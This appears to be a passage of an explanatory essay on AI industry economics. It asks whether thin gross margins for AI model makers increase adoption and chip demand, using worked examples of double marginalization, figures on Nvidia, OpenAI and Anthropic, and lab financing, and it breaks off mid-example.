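# Do thin margins for AI model makers raise adoption and the demand for AI chips?

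## How money passes from AI users to chip makers

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors for training and running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), but Google and Amazon also have their own designs, the TPU and Trainium. Most people and businesses that use AI don't buy these chips. They pay a company that runs a model, that company pays for computing capacity, and the owner of the capacity buys the chips. How much of the users' money reaches chip makers depends partly on how much the companies in between keep. Some argue that when the makers of AI models compete hard and earn little on each sale, AI gets cheaper, more people use it and chip makers sell more. Critics reply that model makers' profits pay for a good part of the chips, or that people use more of a cheaper product without spending more on it.

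Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, both roughly double the figures of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Data centres accounted for about 93 percent of the revenue. A few very large technology companies do much of the buying. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts their combined capital spending plans for 2026 at up to $828 billion: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet (Google's parent), about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI. This spending covers buildings and other infrastructure as well as chips.

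### Who sells what to whom

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the market in which businesses buy model output to use in their own software. Model makers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, design and train the models. Inference providers run trained models on chips they own or rent and sell the output ("inference" means running a model to get an answer). Many model makers also provide inference for their own models. Some buyers go through an aggregator, a marketplace such as OpenRouter that gives access to hundreds of models through one account and charges a fee of about 5 percent.

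Who can act as an inference provider depends on the model. The most capable models are closed, which means that only their makers and companies under contract with them can sell access. Anthropic, for example, sells its Claude models on its own platform and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so any company with enough chips can run it and sell the output. Demirer and colleagues found that some open-weight models had more than 20 providers, which competed on price, speed and reliability.

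The owners of computing capacity are one layer below the inference providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out AI chips alongside their general cloud services, while newer companies called neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, specialise in renting out AI chips. Either kind may own its buildings or lease them. The chips come from merchant vendors, such as Nvidia and AMD, which sell to anyone, or from cloud companies that design chips mainly for their own data centres.

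| Layer | What it sells | Usual unit of billing | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Output of its own models | Tokens, or a monthly subscription | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Inference provider | Output of models it runs, often other companies' | Tokens | Together AI, Microsoft Azure |
| Cloud company | Time on AI chips | Hours of chip use, or contracts for several years | Google Cloud, CoreWeave |
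| Data-centre landlord | A building with power | Kilowatts per month | Core Scientific |
| Chip maker | Chips, or whole racks of them | Purchase price | Nvidia, AMD |

Several companies appear in more than one row. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and sells their output. Amazon designs chips, runs the largest cloud and has invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which trains models on Amazon's chips. SpaceX trains models through xAI and also supplies computing capacity to Anthropic, a competitor. A company like this can accept a thin margin on models and earn the money back on cloud capacity. If it designs its own chips, it also keeps much of the margin that Nvidia would otherwise earn.

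Nvidia's largest customers are designing chips to replace its own. Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, splits Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the October quarter into $60.1 billion from these customers, the largest cloud companies, and $47.5 billion from neoclouds, AI labs and other businesses, which mostly are not designing such chips. Nvidia also has $102 billion in commitments to lease cloud and data-centre capacity, including $32 billion directly with neoclouds, so part of what neoclouds spend on Nvidia chips depends on Nvidia's commitments to them. Nvidia is also expanding into businesses closer to AI users. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) lists an agreement to acquire Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models.

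### Tokens, prices and margins

Businesses pay to use AI models by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Providers quote prices per million tokens, with separate rates for the text a customer sends (prompt tokens) and the text the model returns (completion tokens). Providers also charge for reasoning tokens, the intermediate text some models generate while working out an answer. Completion tokens cost more than prompt tokens because the chips produce an answer one token at a time but can process a whole prompt in a single pass. If a provider charges $2 per million prompt tokens and $10 per million completion tokens, a 500-token summary of a 3,000-token document costs 1.1 cents, with 0.6 cents for the document and 0.5 cents for the summary.

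List prices are a poor guide to what buyers pay per token, because buyers switch models. The effective price is total spending on tokens divided by the number of tokens used. If every model's list price halves and buyers move to models that cost twice as much as their old ones, the effective price stays the same.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, before subtracting the costs of training, research and staff. A model maker that sells a batch of tokens for $10 and pays $4 for the chip time to produce them has a gross margin of 60 percent. If a competitor forces the price down to $5 and the chip time still costs $4, the margin falls to 20 percent. The chip maker NVIDIA reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the October quarter, which left about $87 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue after direct costs. Its operating expenses, which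 include research, were $9.2 billion.

### Where $100 of revenue goes

In August 2026, the bank Barclays modelled two hypothetical AI labs to estimate how customers' payments are divided, and *AI利润格局*, a Chinese-language article by 高, reports the results. When customers pay $100 to a lab that sells mainly by the token, about $35 goes to a cloud company for chip time. The cloud company keeps just under $12 of this as operating profit and spends the other $23 on its infrastructure. A lab that earns mainly from subscriptions pays the cloud company $41, of which the cloud company keeps $19. The difference comes largely from this lab's revenue-sharing deal with its cloud partner, as the infrastructure cost is nearly the same for both labs.

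Most of that cost is equipment. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts chips and other gear at around 80 percent of the cost of a data centre. That share of the $23 is a little over $18, which is probably too high because the $23 also covers running costs such as electricity. Equipment is also a large cost for CoreWeave. According to Tunguz (2026), in *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?*, the company took in $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and recorded $1.89 billion of depreciation and amortization, mostly the purchase cost of equipment spread over its working life. That is 52 cents of each dollar of revenue. Net interest took another 23 cents, and CoreWeave made a loss.

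So somewhat less than a fifth of what a customer pays for AI buys the chips, servers and networking that produced the answer. Chips also have uses other than inference, which complicates the rest of the analysis.

Model makers also use chips for training. The chip time needed for inference grows with use, so generating twice as many tokens from the same model, on the same chips and software, takes about twice the chip time. But a model maker pays for training before it sells any of the new model's output, and the cost doesn't depend on how many people later use the model. Barclays put AI labs' training spending at about 48 percent of their revenue in 2026, down from 96 percent in 2024, and expected 30 percent by 2028. On these figures, the labs still spend more on training than on serving customers. Counting both training and inference, cloud companies' AI revenue comes to about 90 cents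 for every dollar the labs take in.

AI model makers pay for training with gross profit on tokens and money from investors, in proportions that have shifted quickly. For example, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing that the company spent about $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Early in 2025, customers therefore covered well under half of the computing bill, and investors, who have put in $141.1 billion to date, covered the rest. By mid-2026, revenue was about twice the bill. The figures do not separate training from inference, so they cannot be used to calculate the margin on tokens alone.

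Chip orders also come before token sales. A data-centre owner pays for chips when they arrive and recovers the money over years, often under contracts signed before anyone knows how much use there will be. Tully puts Anthropic's computing contracts at $630 billion, 70 percent of which the company cannot cancel, while Parekh puts them at about $800 billion. Both totals are far larger than the $11.6 billion that Anthropic earned in the second quarter. Across the industry, Barclays expected AI labs to take in $137 billion in 2026, about a sixth of the $828 billion in capital spending that the five large companies plan. Some of that capacity will serve advertising, search and ordinary cloud customers, but a good deal of present chip buying must still depend on expected sales, with the cash coming from the buyers' other businesses and from borrowing. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that four of the five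 companies, all but Microsoft, spent more on capital investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in.

### The question and three answers to it

One more definition is necessary. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1 percent, all else equal. (Strictly the number is negative, since price and quantity move in opposite directions, but a common shorthand drops the sign.) Take a firm that buys 100 million tokens a month at $2 per million, for $200, and suppose the price halves:

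- At an elasticity of 0.5, the firm buys about 141 million tokens and spends $141.
- At an elasticity of 1, it buys 200 million and still spends $200.
- At an elasticity of 1.5, it buys about 283 million and spends $283.

If the price changes by a factor of *k* and the elasticity *e* is constant, spending changes by a factor of *k* to the power 1 − *e*. When *e* = 1, the exponent is zero, so spending is the same at any price.

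The question is how thinner gross margins for model makers affect adoption, compute and chip revenue, which is narrower than how cheaper AI affects them. When a model maker lowers token prices by accepting a thinner margin, the chip time per token doesn't change, so every additional token requires additional chip time. Token prices also fall when chips improve or better software gets more tokens out of each chip, but these changes reduce the chip time per token. If a model comes to need half as much chip time per token, use has to double just to keep the same chips busy.

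If competition cuts the price of the $10 batch of tokens to $5, and the chip time still costs $4 per batch, then at an elasticity of 1 customers buy two batches and still spend $10. Spending on chip time for inference rises from $4 to $8, while gross profit, which helps to pay for training, falls from $6 to $2.

Adoption, compute and chip revenue don't always rise together. Adoption is how many people and businesses use AI, and for how much of what they do. Compute is the amount of chip capacity in use, and chip revenue is the money chip makers take in. Adoption can spread through small models that need little compute. Compute can grow while chip revenue stays flat, if each new generation of chips does more work per dollar. Nvidia's revenue can also grow more slowly than other chip makers' if the new work runs on Google's TPUs.

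There are three views on whether thin margins for model makers raise demand for chips. The first is that they do, because models and chips are complements (goods that people use together), so cheaper models sell more chips. The effect is larger where each firm in the chain has been adding its own markup, which reduces sales, a problem economists call double marginalization. The second view is that thin margins reduce chip orders, because model makers pay for training and for capacity ahead of demand with their profits and with money from investors who expect profits. The third is that cheaper tokens raise use, but customers do more with roughly the same budget, so little new money reaches chip makers.

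## The case that thin model margins sell more chips

The French mathematician Augustin Cournot used brass to explain the theory of complements in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838). Brass is an alloy of copper and zinc, and Cournot at first assumed that neither metal had any other use. When many firms compete to produce each metal, an increase in the cost of producing copper raises the price of both copper and brass. People then buy less brass, so zinc producers sell less, and at a lower price. Conversely, when copper gets cheaper, zinc producers sell more, and at a higher price. In its simplest form, the claim about AI is the same, with models in place of copper and chips in place of zinc. Cournot also considered a component with a fixed limit on output. If zinc producers are already at such a limit, cheaper copper raises the price of zinc but not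 the amount they sell.

Joel Spolsky, a software developer, turned the idea into business advice in *Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay on his blog Joel on Software. Spolsky advises companies to "commoditize" their products' complements, which means encouraging so much competition among interchangeable sellers that they can charge little more than cost. For example, Microsoft gave IBM a non-exclusive license to its PC operating system, so it could also license the system to companies that copied IBM's machine. Competition made PCs cheap and left PC makers with very thin margins, while Microsoft sold more copies of its operating system. A chip maker that followed this advice would want model makers to face similar competition and earn similarly thin margins.

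But Spolsky thought that hardware companies would struggle to do this to software, because users notice small differences between programs. He could move a hard drive from an IBM computer to a Dell one without trouble, but a single keyboard shortcut kept him from changing browsers. AI models also seem to differ enough for Anthropic to charge more than 50 times as much as DeepSeek. *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives July prices per million output tokens of $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5, $15 for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 87 cents for DeepSeek V4.

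### Two markups on one product

Double marginalization strengthens the argument when chip makers and model makers both have power over their prices. When each adds a markup, the two firms together sell less and earn less than a single owner of both would, because neither considers how its own markup reduces the other's sales.

Economists usually credit the idea to Spengler (1950), in *Vertical Integration and Antitrust Policy*. Linnemer (2022), in *Doubling Back on Double Marginalization*, traces it back to Cournot, who proved that brass costs more when separate monopolists sell the copper and the zinc than when one monopolist sells both. The American engineer Charles Ellet reached the same result for canals and railways in 1839 and calculated that dividing a line between two companies would raise the total toll by a third. According to Linnemer, Spengler's own contribution was to use the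 idea to argue that antitrust law should not automatically forbid a supplier and its customer to merge.

A small example shows how much the model maker's margin can affect the chip maker's profit. Suppose each unit of AI needs one chip, a chip costs 20 to make, and customers buy *Q* = 100 − *p* units of AI at price *p*. A single chip maker sets the chip price, *w*, and then a single model maker, whose only cost is chips, sets *p*.

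1. The model maker earns (*p* − *w*)(100 − *p*). This is largest halfway between *w* and 100, so *p* = (100 + *w*)/2 and sales are (100 − *w*)/2.
2. The chip maker anticipates this. It earns (*w* − 20)(100 − *w*)/2, which is largest when *w* = 60.
3. The price of AI is therefore 80 and sales are 20. The chip maker earns 40 on each of 20 chips, or 800, and the model maker earns 20 on each, or 400.

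Suppose instead that many identical model makers compete until the price of AI equals the price of a chip. At any chip price *w*, sales are then 100 − *w*, twice what they were before. Doubling sales at every price doesn't change which price is best, so the chip maker still charges 60. The price of AI falls to 60, sales rise to 40, and the chip maker's profit doubles to 1,600, while model makers earn nothing. A single company that made both chips and models would also charge 60 and earn 1,600, so competition among model makers gives the chip maker as much profit as it would make by owning its customer.

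Between these extremes, suppose *n* rival model makers each decide how much to produce. Each earns *q*(100 − *Q* − *w*), where *q* is its own output and *Q* is their total output. Each expands until 100 − *Q* − *w* = *q*. Since the rivals are identical, *Q* = *nq*, which gives *Q* = (100 − *w*)*n*/(*n* + 1). The chip maker's best price is again 60, so sales are 40*n*/(*n* + 1).

| Model makers | Price of AI | Model makers' gross margin | Chips sold | Chip maker's profit | Model makers' combined profit |
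|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 25% | 20 | 800 | 400 |
| 2 | 73.3 | 18% | 26.7 | 1,067 | 356 |
| 3 | 70 | 14% | 30 | 1,200 | 300 |
| 5 | 66.7 | 10% | 33.3 | 1,333 | 222 |
| 10 | 63.6 | 6% | 36.4 | 1,455 | 132 |
| Perfect competition | 60 | 0% | 40 | 1,600 | 0 |

The first few rivals add the most to chip sales. Three model makers already bring half of the possible gain, and going from *n* rivals to perfect competition raises chip sales by only 1/*n*. The remaining gain therefore depends on how competitive the model market already is. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration that reaches 10,000 for a monopoly, at about 1,150 for the use of frontier models. A market of about nine equal firms would have the same index. With nine rivals in the example, perfect competition would add only 11 percent to chip sales. However, usage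 shares are a rough guide to pricing power, so real markups could be larger than this suggests.

The example also leaves out the cloud company that usually stands between the chip maker and the model maker. If it is a monopolist too, Linnemer's formula for longer chains gives an AI price of 90 and sales of only 10. Competition among model makers would then cut the price to 80 and double sales to 20, but sales would not reach the 40 possible without the cloud company's markup.

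The chip price stays at 60 throughout because demand is a straight line. Linnemer notes that economists have proved this result only under restrictive assumptions. It also holds when the price elasticity is constant. At an elasticity of 2, the chip price is 40 with or without competition, the price of AI falls from 80 to 40, and sales quadruple. With other demand curves, the chip maker might want to change its price, but competition can't hurt it, since it can always keep its old price and sell more chips. The best feature of the argument is that it doesn't require people to spend more on AI in total, only to use more of it when it gets cheaper, as long as each unit still needs the same number of chips and training plays no part.

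### More companies training, and more companies buying

The example leaves out training. Each new model maker usually trains its own model, and ten companies with ten similar models need far more training chips than one company with one model. The chip maker sells chips for all of this training, even though much of it is duplicated effort and customers may gain little from the tenth model.

Training costs also limit how many companies can enter. Suppose that every model maker in the example has to buy one chip for training, and that the chip price stays at 60. With four rivals, each earns 64 from sales, just enough to cover the 60 for its training chip. A fifth rival would reduce those earnings to 44, so the market can support at most four. Together they buy 32 chips to serve customers and four for training, or 36 in total, compared with 21 for a monopolist. If training takes four chips,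 only one model maker can cover the cost, and total chip sales fall to 24. Higher training costs therefore reduce the number of rivals and preserve more of the double markup.

Poolside, an American startup that built AI models for programming, found the cost of entry too high. TNW's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory* (2026) quotes from the company's letter to its investors. At the end of 2025, Poolside had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 Nvidia chips. It missed the deadline and lost the cluster. The founders believed 10,000 to 20,000 of those chips would have been enough for a model that rivalled the frontier, but that the next year's frontier would require a cluster "far more than an order of magnitude larger".

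Having more model makers could also weaken buyers' bargaining power over chip prices. So far the chip maker has named a price and its customers have accepted it. A sole model maker could bargain, because the chip maker would have nobody else to sell to. Suppose the two agree to produce 40 units, which maximises their joint profit at 1,600, and split that profit equally. The chip price is then 40 and the chip maker earns 800. If the chip maker instead faces many small buyers and can do without any one of them, it charges 60 and earns the full 1,600. Sales are 40 units either way, so weaker buyers raise the chip maker's profit without increasing chip sales.

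According to 杨's *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权*, a Chinese-language article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, Nvidia supports open models partly to keep AI products from becoming too concentrated in a few large companies. However, most model makers rent their chips, so the companies that negotiate with Nvidia are often cloud companies. *Artificial Intelligence* puts the three largest at 63 percent of the market for large-scale cloud infrastructure. If a hundred new model makers all rent from those three, Nvidia still faces the same three buyers. The argument that more model makers would strengthen Nvidia's bargaining position works better if the newcomers buy their own machines or rent from smaller clouds.

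### Huang and Morgan Stanley on open models

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, has been the best-known advocate of this view. Nvidia and other chip stocks fell after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, partly because investors feared that cheaper and more efficient models would weaken the case for building so many data centres. Huang replied the following week, in an interview that Axios published as *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, that "free AI should be great for chips." He argued that investors had made the same mistake about DeepSeek in January 2025, and that cheaper, open models would bring in more people and businesses, who would need more chips and data centres.

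Huang did not think that this growth would come at the expense of OpenAI and Anthropic. He said open models introduce more people to AI, and many of them will still pay for closed services that are more convenient and reliable or perform better. In the worked example, by contrast, the chip maker gains while model makers lose all their profit. Huang gave Axios no estimate of how many people start with an open model and later pay for a closed one.

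Huang's argument also leaves open why AI gets cheaper. More use means more chips if open models are cheap because their makers charge little or nothing, but not necessarily if they are cheap because they need less computing. The investors who sold their shares in July were worried about efficiency as well as price, so Huang's argument doesn't fully address their concerns.

In Liang's *How Nvidia is leveraging DeepSeek R1 surge to cement hardware–model domination*, Huang also points to DeepSeek's R1 model as evidence, crediting it with speeding up application development and increasing demand for chips, infrastructure and energy. Nvidia's sales have grown a great deal since R1 came out, but so have the abilities of closed models and the budgets of the companies that build them, so the timing is weak evidence that R1 caused the growth.

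Morgan Stanley made a related argument in August 2026, in a report on open-weight models that the Taiwanese news site cnyes summarised in Chinese. The bank expects lower costs to speed up adoption and possibly to produce a Jevons paradox, in which companies apply cheaper AI to so many more tasks that total use of chips and electricity rises. It adds that open weights remove only the licence fee. A company that uses them still pays for chips or cloud services, and for fine-tuning, maintenance and security. This distinction matters for the argument about margins because companies still need chips even when the model maker takes no cut.

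Morgan Stanley sets out three possible futures. In one, closed models stay ahead and a few rich labs dominate. In another, companies use closed models for difficult work and open ones for cheap, high-volume work. In the third, open models nearly catch up, the price of access falls sharply, and some of the work moves from public clouds to private data centres, office servers and personal devices. The bank counts Nvidia as the biggest winner in all three. That offers little support for the claim that thin margins are better for chip sales than high ones, because Nvidia would have to sell more in the third future than in the first, and the cnyes summary doesn't include that comparison.

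Morgan Stanley cites figures that support different conclusions about whether lower prices would increase AI use. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in December 2025 that companies could cut their average costs by up to about 70 percent by switching from closed to open models. If most buyers saved close to that much, the price cut would be large enough to bring in new uses. But the bank also puts the benefit of an average AI task at about $55, against $2 to $5 for the inference, so cutting the cost from $5 to $2 would hardly change the decision to use AI for that task. The cut would bring in tasks worth between $2 and $5, and how many chips they would need depends on how common they are, which an average doesn't show.

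### Nvidia's own open models

Nvidia has acted on this view by building models and giving them away. It released the first model in its Nemotron series in November 2023, according to The Next Platform's *The Open Agentic AI World According To Nvidia* (2026). Nemotron 3 comes in three main sizes, Nano, Super and Ultra. Nvidia designed the smallest, which has 30 billion parameters, to use no more than about 3 billion at a time, which reduces the computation it needs. Liang reports that when Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Super in March 2026, it also planned to invest $26 billion in open models over five years. WIRED had reported the plan, and Nvidia confirmed it.

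Later that month Nvidia set up the Nemotron Coalition with eight companies, including Mistral AI, Perplexity, Cursor and Thinking Machines Lab. According to Nvidia's announcement (2026), Mistral AI and Nvidia will develop a base model together on Nvidia's cloud service, and the other members will contribute data, testing and expertise. Anyone will be able to adapt the model, which will also be the basis for Nemotron 4. Companies that share a base model don't each have to train one from scratch, so the coalition could reduce the duplicated training described above. Nvidia may be giving up some training sales in the hope of more sales for fine-tuning and inference. But the members plan to keep developing their own models, so the coalition probably won't replace much of their training.

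In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay Poolside $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to its model-building software. Nvidia also offered jobs to 109 of Poolside's staff and invested $1 billion in the company. The Korean news site inews24, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the engineers will work on Nemotron. TNW notes that Nvidia hasn't explained why the licence is worth so much. A month later Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. The Chinese technology site IT168 reports that after Huang's resignation, his interim successor, Colette Kress, told analysts that Nvidia would continue to support open models. As evidence that open models were speeding up adoption, Kress said that the number of tokens processed each week on OpenRouter had risen 35-fold in a year. But OpenRouter also sells access to closed models, so the total doesn't show how much of the growth came from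 open ones.

Nvidia has an interest in persuading people that cheap models are good for the industry. Its spending looks like better evidence than its executives' statements, but even a small effect on chip sales would justify that spending. The $26 billion plan comes to $5.2 billion a year. Nvidia's data-centre sales were $107.6 billion in the October quarter, or about $430 billion a year at that rate. At a gross margin of 75 percent, the plan would pay for itself if it raised those sales by about 1.6 percent.

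Nvidia could also sell more chips by taking customers from rivals, even if the total number of chips sold stayed the same. It tunes its open models for its own chips, while some closed models run on chips from Google or Amazon. It also has engineering reasons to build models. Liang quotes Kari Briski, a vice president at Nvidia, as saying that the company uses them to test its computing, storage and networking equipment and to plan future hardware. However, Nvidia has invested in some of the model makers whose prices its free models might undercut, which suggests it thinks their profits may matter.

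### Contracts, shareholdings and chips per token

In the textbook case of double markup, as Slade (2020) describes it, each level is a monopoly and the two products are used in fixed proportions. Neither condition fits AI very well, and even when both hold, the chip maker has other ways to remove the second markup.

The chip maker can sell more chips by changing how it charges. In the example with a single model maker, suppose the chip maker sells chips at their cost of 20 and adds a fixed fee of 1,000. The model maker now chooses a price of 60, sells 40 units and earns 1,600 before the fee. The chip maker gets 1,000 instead of 800, and the model maker keeps 600 instead of 400. Chip sales double without any competition among model makers. Linnemer also cites research showing that voluntary limits on prices can solve the problem.

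Another way is to own part of the customer, but in the example a small stake achieves little. A chip maker that received a quarter of the model maker's profit would lower its chip price from 60 to about 54, and sales would rise from 20 to about 23, compared with 40 under full ownership. Hart and Tirole (1990) point out that independent firms could in principle share profits as if they had merged, but that a firm can divert money or misstate its profits when another company has a claim on them. Fixed fees require both sides to agree in advance on what the chips will be worth, which is difficult in a market that changes this quickly. Competition among model makers requires no such agreement, so it still has some advantage for the chip maker.

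The assumption that each unit of AI takes one chip is a bigger problem. Once its rivals have cut their margins, a model maker can undercut them further mainly by using less chip time. Suppose competing model makers learn to produce a unit of AI with half a chip. At a chip price of 60, the price of AI falls from 60 to 30 and use rises from 40 units to 70, but chip sales drop from 40 to 35. A chip maker without rivals would raise its price to 110. It would then sell only 22.5 chips but earn 2,025, more than the 1,600 it earned before. A chip maker with strong rivals might have to stay at 60, and would earn 1,400. Wider use of AI can therefore reduce chip sales, and chip profits can rise or fall, even when model makers earn nothing.

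Nvidia's own models show the same tendency. The Next Platform reports that Nvidia's developers made Nemotron 3 Super four times as efficient in its use of memory and computing. Nvidia is betting that use will grow faster than efficiency. It has some reason to, since systems in which several AI agents work together can generate up to 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. But this growth comes from new kinds of use, and it could well have happened even if model makers' margins had been higher.

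Thin margins may also lead a supplier's customers to invest less. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) models a company that sells the use of its AI model to two competing firms, which pay to adapt it with their own data. When competition lowers the prices these firms can charge, they gain less from improving their products and have less reason to pay for the adaptation. The paper finds that fiercer price competition can reduce the supplier's profit and increase the profits of the two firms. The supplier in this study is a model maker rather than a chip maker, but chip makers also depend on their customers' willingness to invest. If thin margins led model makers to train less, a chip maker's total sales could fall even if it sold more chips for inference.

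## The case that chip makers need profitable model makers

AI labs spend more on computing to develop models than to serve customers, and they rely on gross profit and investors to fund that development. If competition pushes token prices down to the cost of producing tokens, the gross profit disappears and investors have little reason to invest. People would still use more AI because it was cheaper, but chip makers could lose more in training orders than they gained in inference orders, and the lost orders would be among their largest.

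### How much computing goes to research and training

Anthropic's prospectus gives the most recent split between research and serving customers. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development. Serving tokens cost $2.4 billion, or 27 percent of the total, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Press reports collected by the research group Epoch AI suggest that OpenAI's split was similar in 2024, with training and research taking around 70 percent of its computing costs. Barclays' estimates for AI labs in general imply a lower share for training and research, a little over half.

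These shares determine how much extra use would make up for lost training. Halving research and training would have cut Anthropic's spending on computing by about $3.25 billion in the first half of 2026. To fill the gap, its spending on inference would have had to rise to about 2.4 times its actual level, or 1.6 times using Barclays' shares. Either increase is possible in a market growing this fast, but some of that growth would have happened without thinner margins and so wouldn't count as compensation.

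### Who pays for it

OpenAI still depends on investors. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports revenue of $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion the quarter before. Customers therefore covered a little under half of OpenAI's costs. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock compensation, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026, in Chinese). It also differs from the amount of cash OpenAI used up. The loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09 even though OpenAI cut its prices aggressively.

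OpenAI has promised to spend far more. Tully (2025), in *Nvidia looked invincible. Now it's showing cracks*, put its infrastructure commitments at around $1.4 trillion in November 2025, including $300 billion for projects that Oracle will build. That total is a year old, but it still equals 28 years of revenue at the rate OpenAI reached in September 2026, about $50 billion a year.

Investors have so far covered the difference. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or 25 times its annual revenue. That valuation makes sense only if investors expect large profits later. At the third-quarter rate, OpenAI's adjusted losses come to about $44 billion a year, which it could raise by selling about 3.5 percent of the company at the current valuation. If investors came to expect margins like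 those of PC makers and valued OpenAI at a tenth as much, it would have to sell 35 percent. The prospect of thin margins could therefore cut off money for training well before thin margins appeared in the accounts.

Anthropic's customers, by contrast, now pay for its research as well as its inference, which makes its training budget more sensitive to token prices. The research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year, and that its revenue for the quarter was 1.7 times that amount. The company made a small operating loss in the quarter, but its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over nine months. If its average price had been 42 percent lower in the third quarter and use had stayed the same, revenue would only just have covered the computing bill, with nothing left for staff. Customers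 would have used more at the lower price, but serving them would have added to the bill.

A price cut wouldn't affect all chip orders at once. Anthropic can't cancel most of its computing contracts, so much of the spending would continue for years whatever happened to its margins. Exceptions include a deal with SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month that either side can cancel, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic's customers have made much smaller commitments. Kahn reports that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and that in June 2026 customers had committed to about $10.8 billion in revenue that Anthropic had not yet earned. Anthropic's prospectus warns that it may have to lower token prices. A fall in margins would probably reduce new contracts first, and chip makers would notice when the existing ones ran out.

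### Borrowing against future revenue

Labs also use debt, which makes the link between expected profit and chip orders more explicit. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of loans behind Anthropic's plan to build its own computing capacity. The largest part, $34.5 billion, pays for Google TPUs:

1. Banks and investment funds lend to a company that exists only for this deal.
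2. That company buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's lease payments go towards interest and repayment.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps to make the TPUs, can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt up to a limit.

The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, where Google provides similar support.

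Most lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on loans with Broadcom's support. Those who lent the last $4.5 billion without it asked for 8.5 percent. Epoch AI notes that this difference overstates the value of Broadcom's support, since the lenders who have it are also repaid first. Still, an extra 2.75 points on the $24 billion borrowed at 5.75 percent would cost $660 million a year. If lenders trusted model makers less because they expected competition to erode profits, the same chips would cost more to finance.

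Lenders arranged much of this money in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, which counts against the claim that chip orders need current profits. But the loans still depend on Anthropic having enough revenue for five years of payments, or on a supplier paying instead. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a similar assumption across the industry, that labs will earn a surplus and pass it back to cover their suppliers' debts. Morgan Stanley has warned that up to $300 billion of bonds funding neocloud construction could be vulnerable if token prices don't keep up.

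### Does competition weaken the incentive to train?

Even a lab with plenty of cash will pay to develop a new model only if it expects to earn back the cost before competitors match it. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best open-weight models four months behind the best closed ones.

Followers may also pay less than the leader to develop a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about 10 percent of that on the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models it never released. A company that already knows which ideas work can skip some of this spending, and it can train on the leader's output. Anthropic has said that the Chinese company MiniMax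 extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to use for training.

If followers skip experiments, final runs should take up a larger share of their budgets. That share was 23 percent at MiniMax, which fits this prediction, but only 12 percent at Z.ai, another Chinese company. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

Economists have long disagreed about whether competition helps or harms innovation. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Joseph Schumpeter argued that large firms with some protection from rivals were responsible for much of economic progress, because their profits pay for research and the prospect of a temporary monopoly makes it worth the risk. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than a firm in a competitive market, because the new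 product partly replaces the profit the monopolist already earns on its old one, and the competitive firm has no such profit to lose.

Arrow's argument works in the market described earlier, where each unit of AI needs one chip, chips cost 60 and customers buy 100 − *p* units. Suppose a training run produces a model worth 20 more per unit to every customer, so they buy 120 − *p* units.

- A monopolist raises its price from 80 to 90 and sells 30 units instead of 20. Its profit before training costs rises from 400 to 900, a gain of 500.
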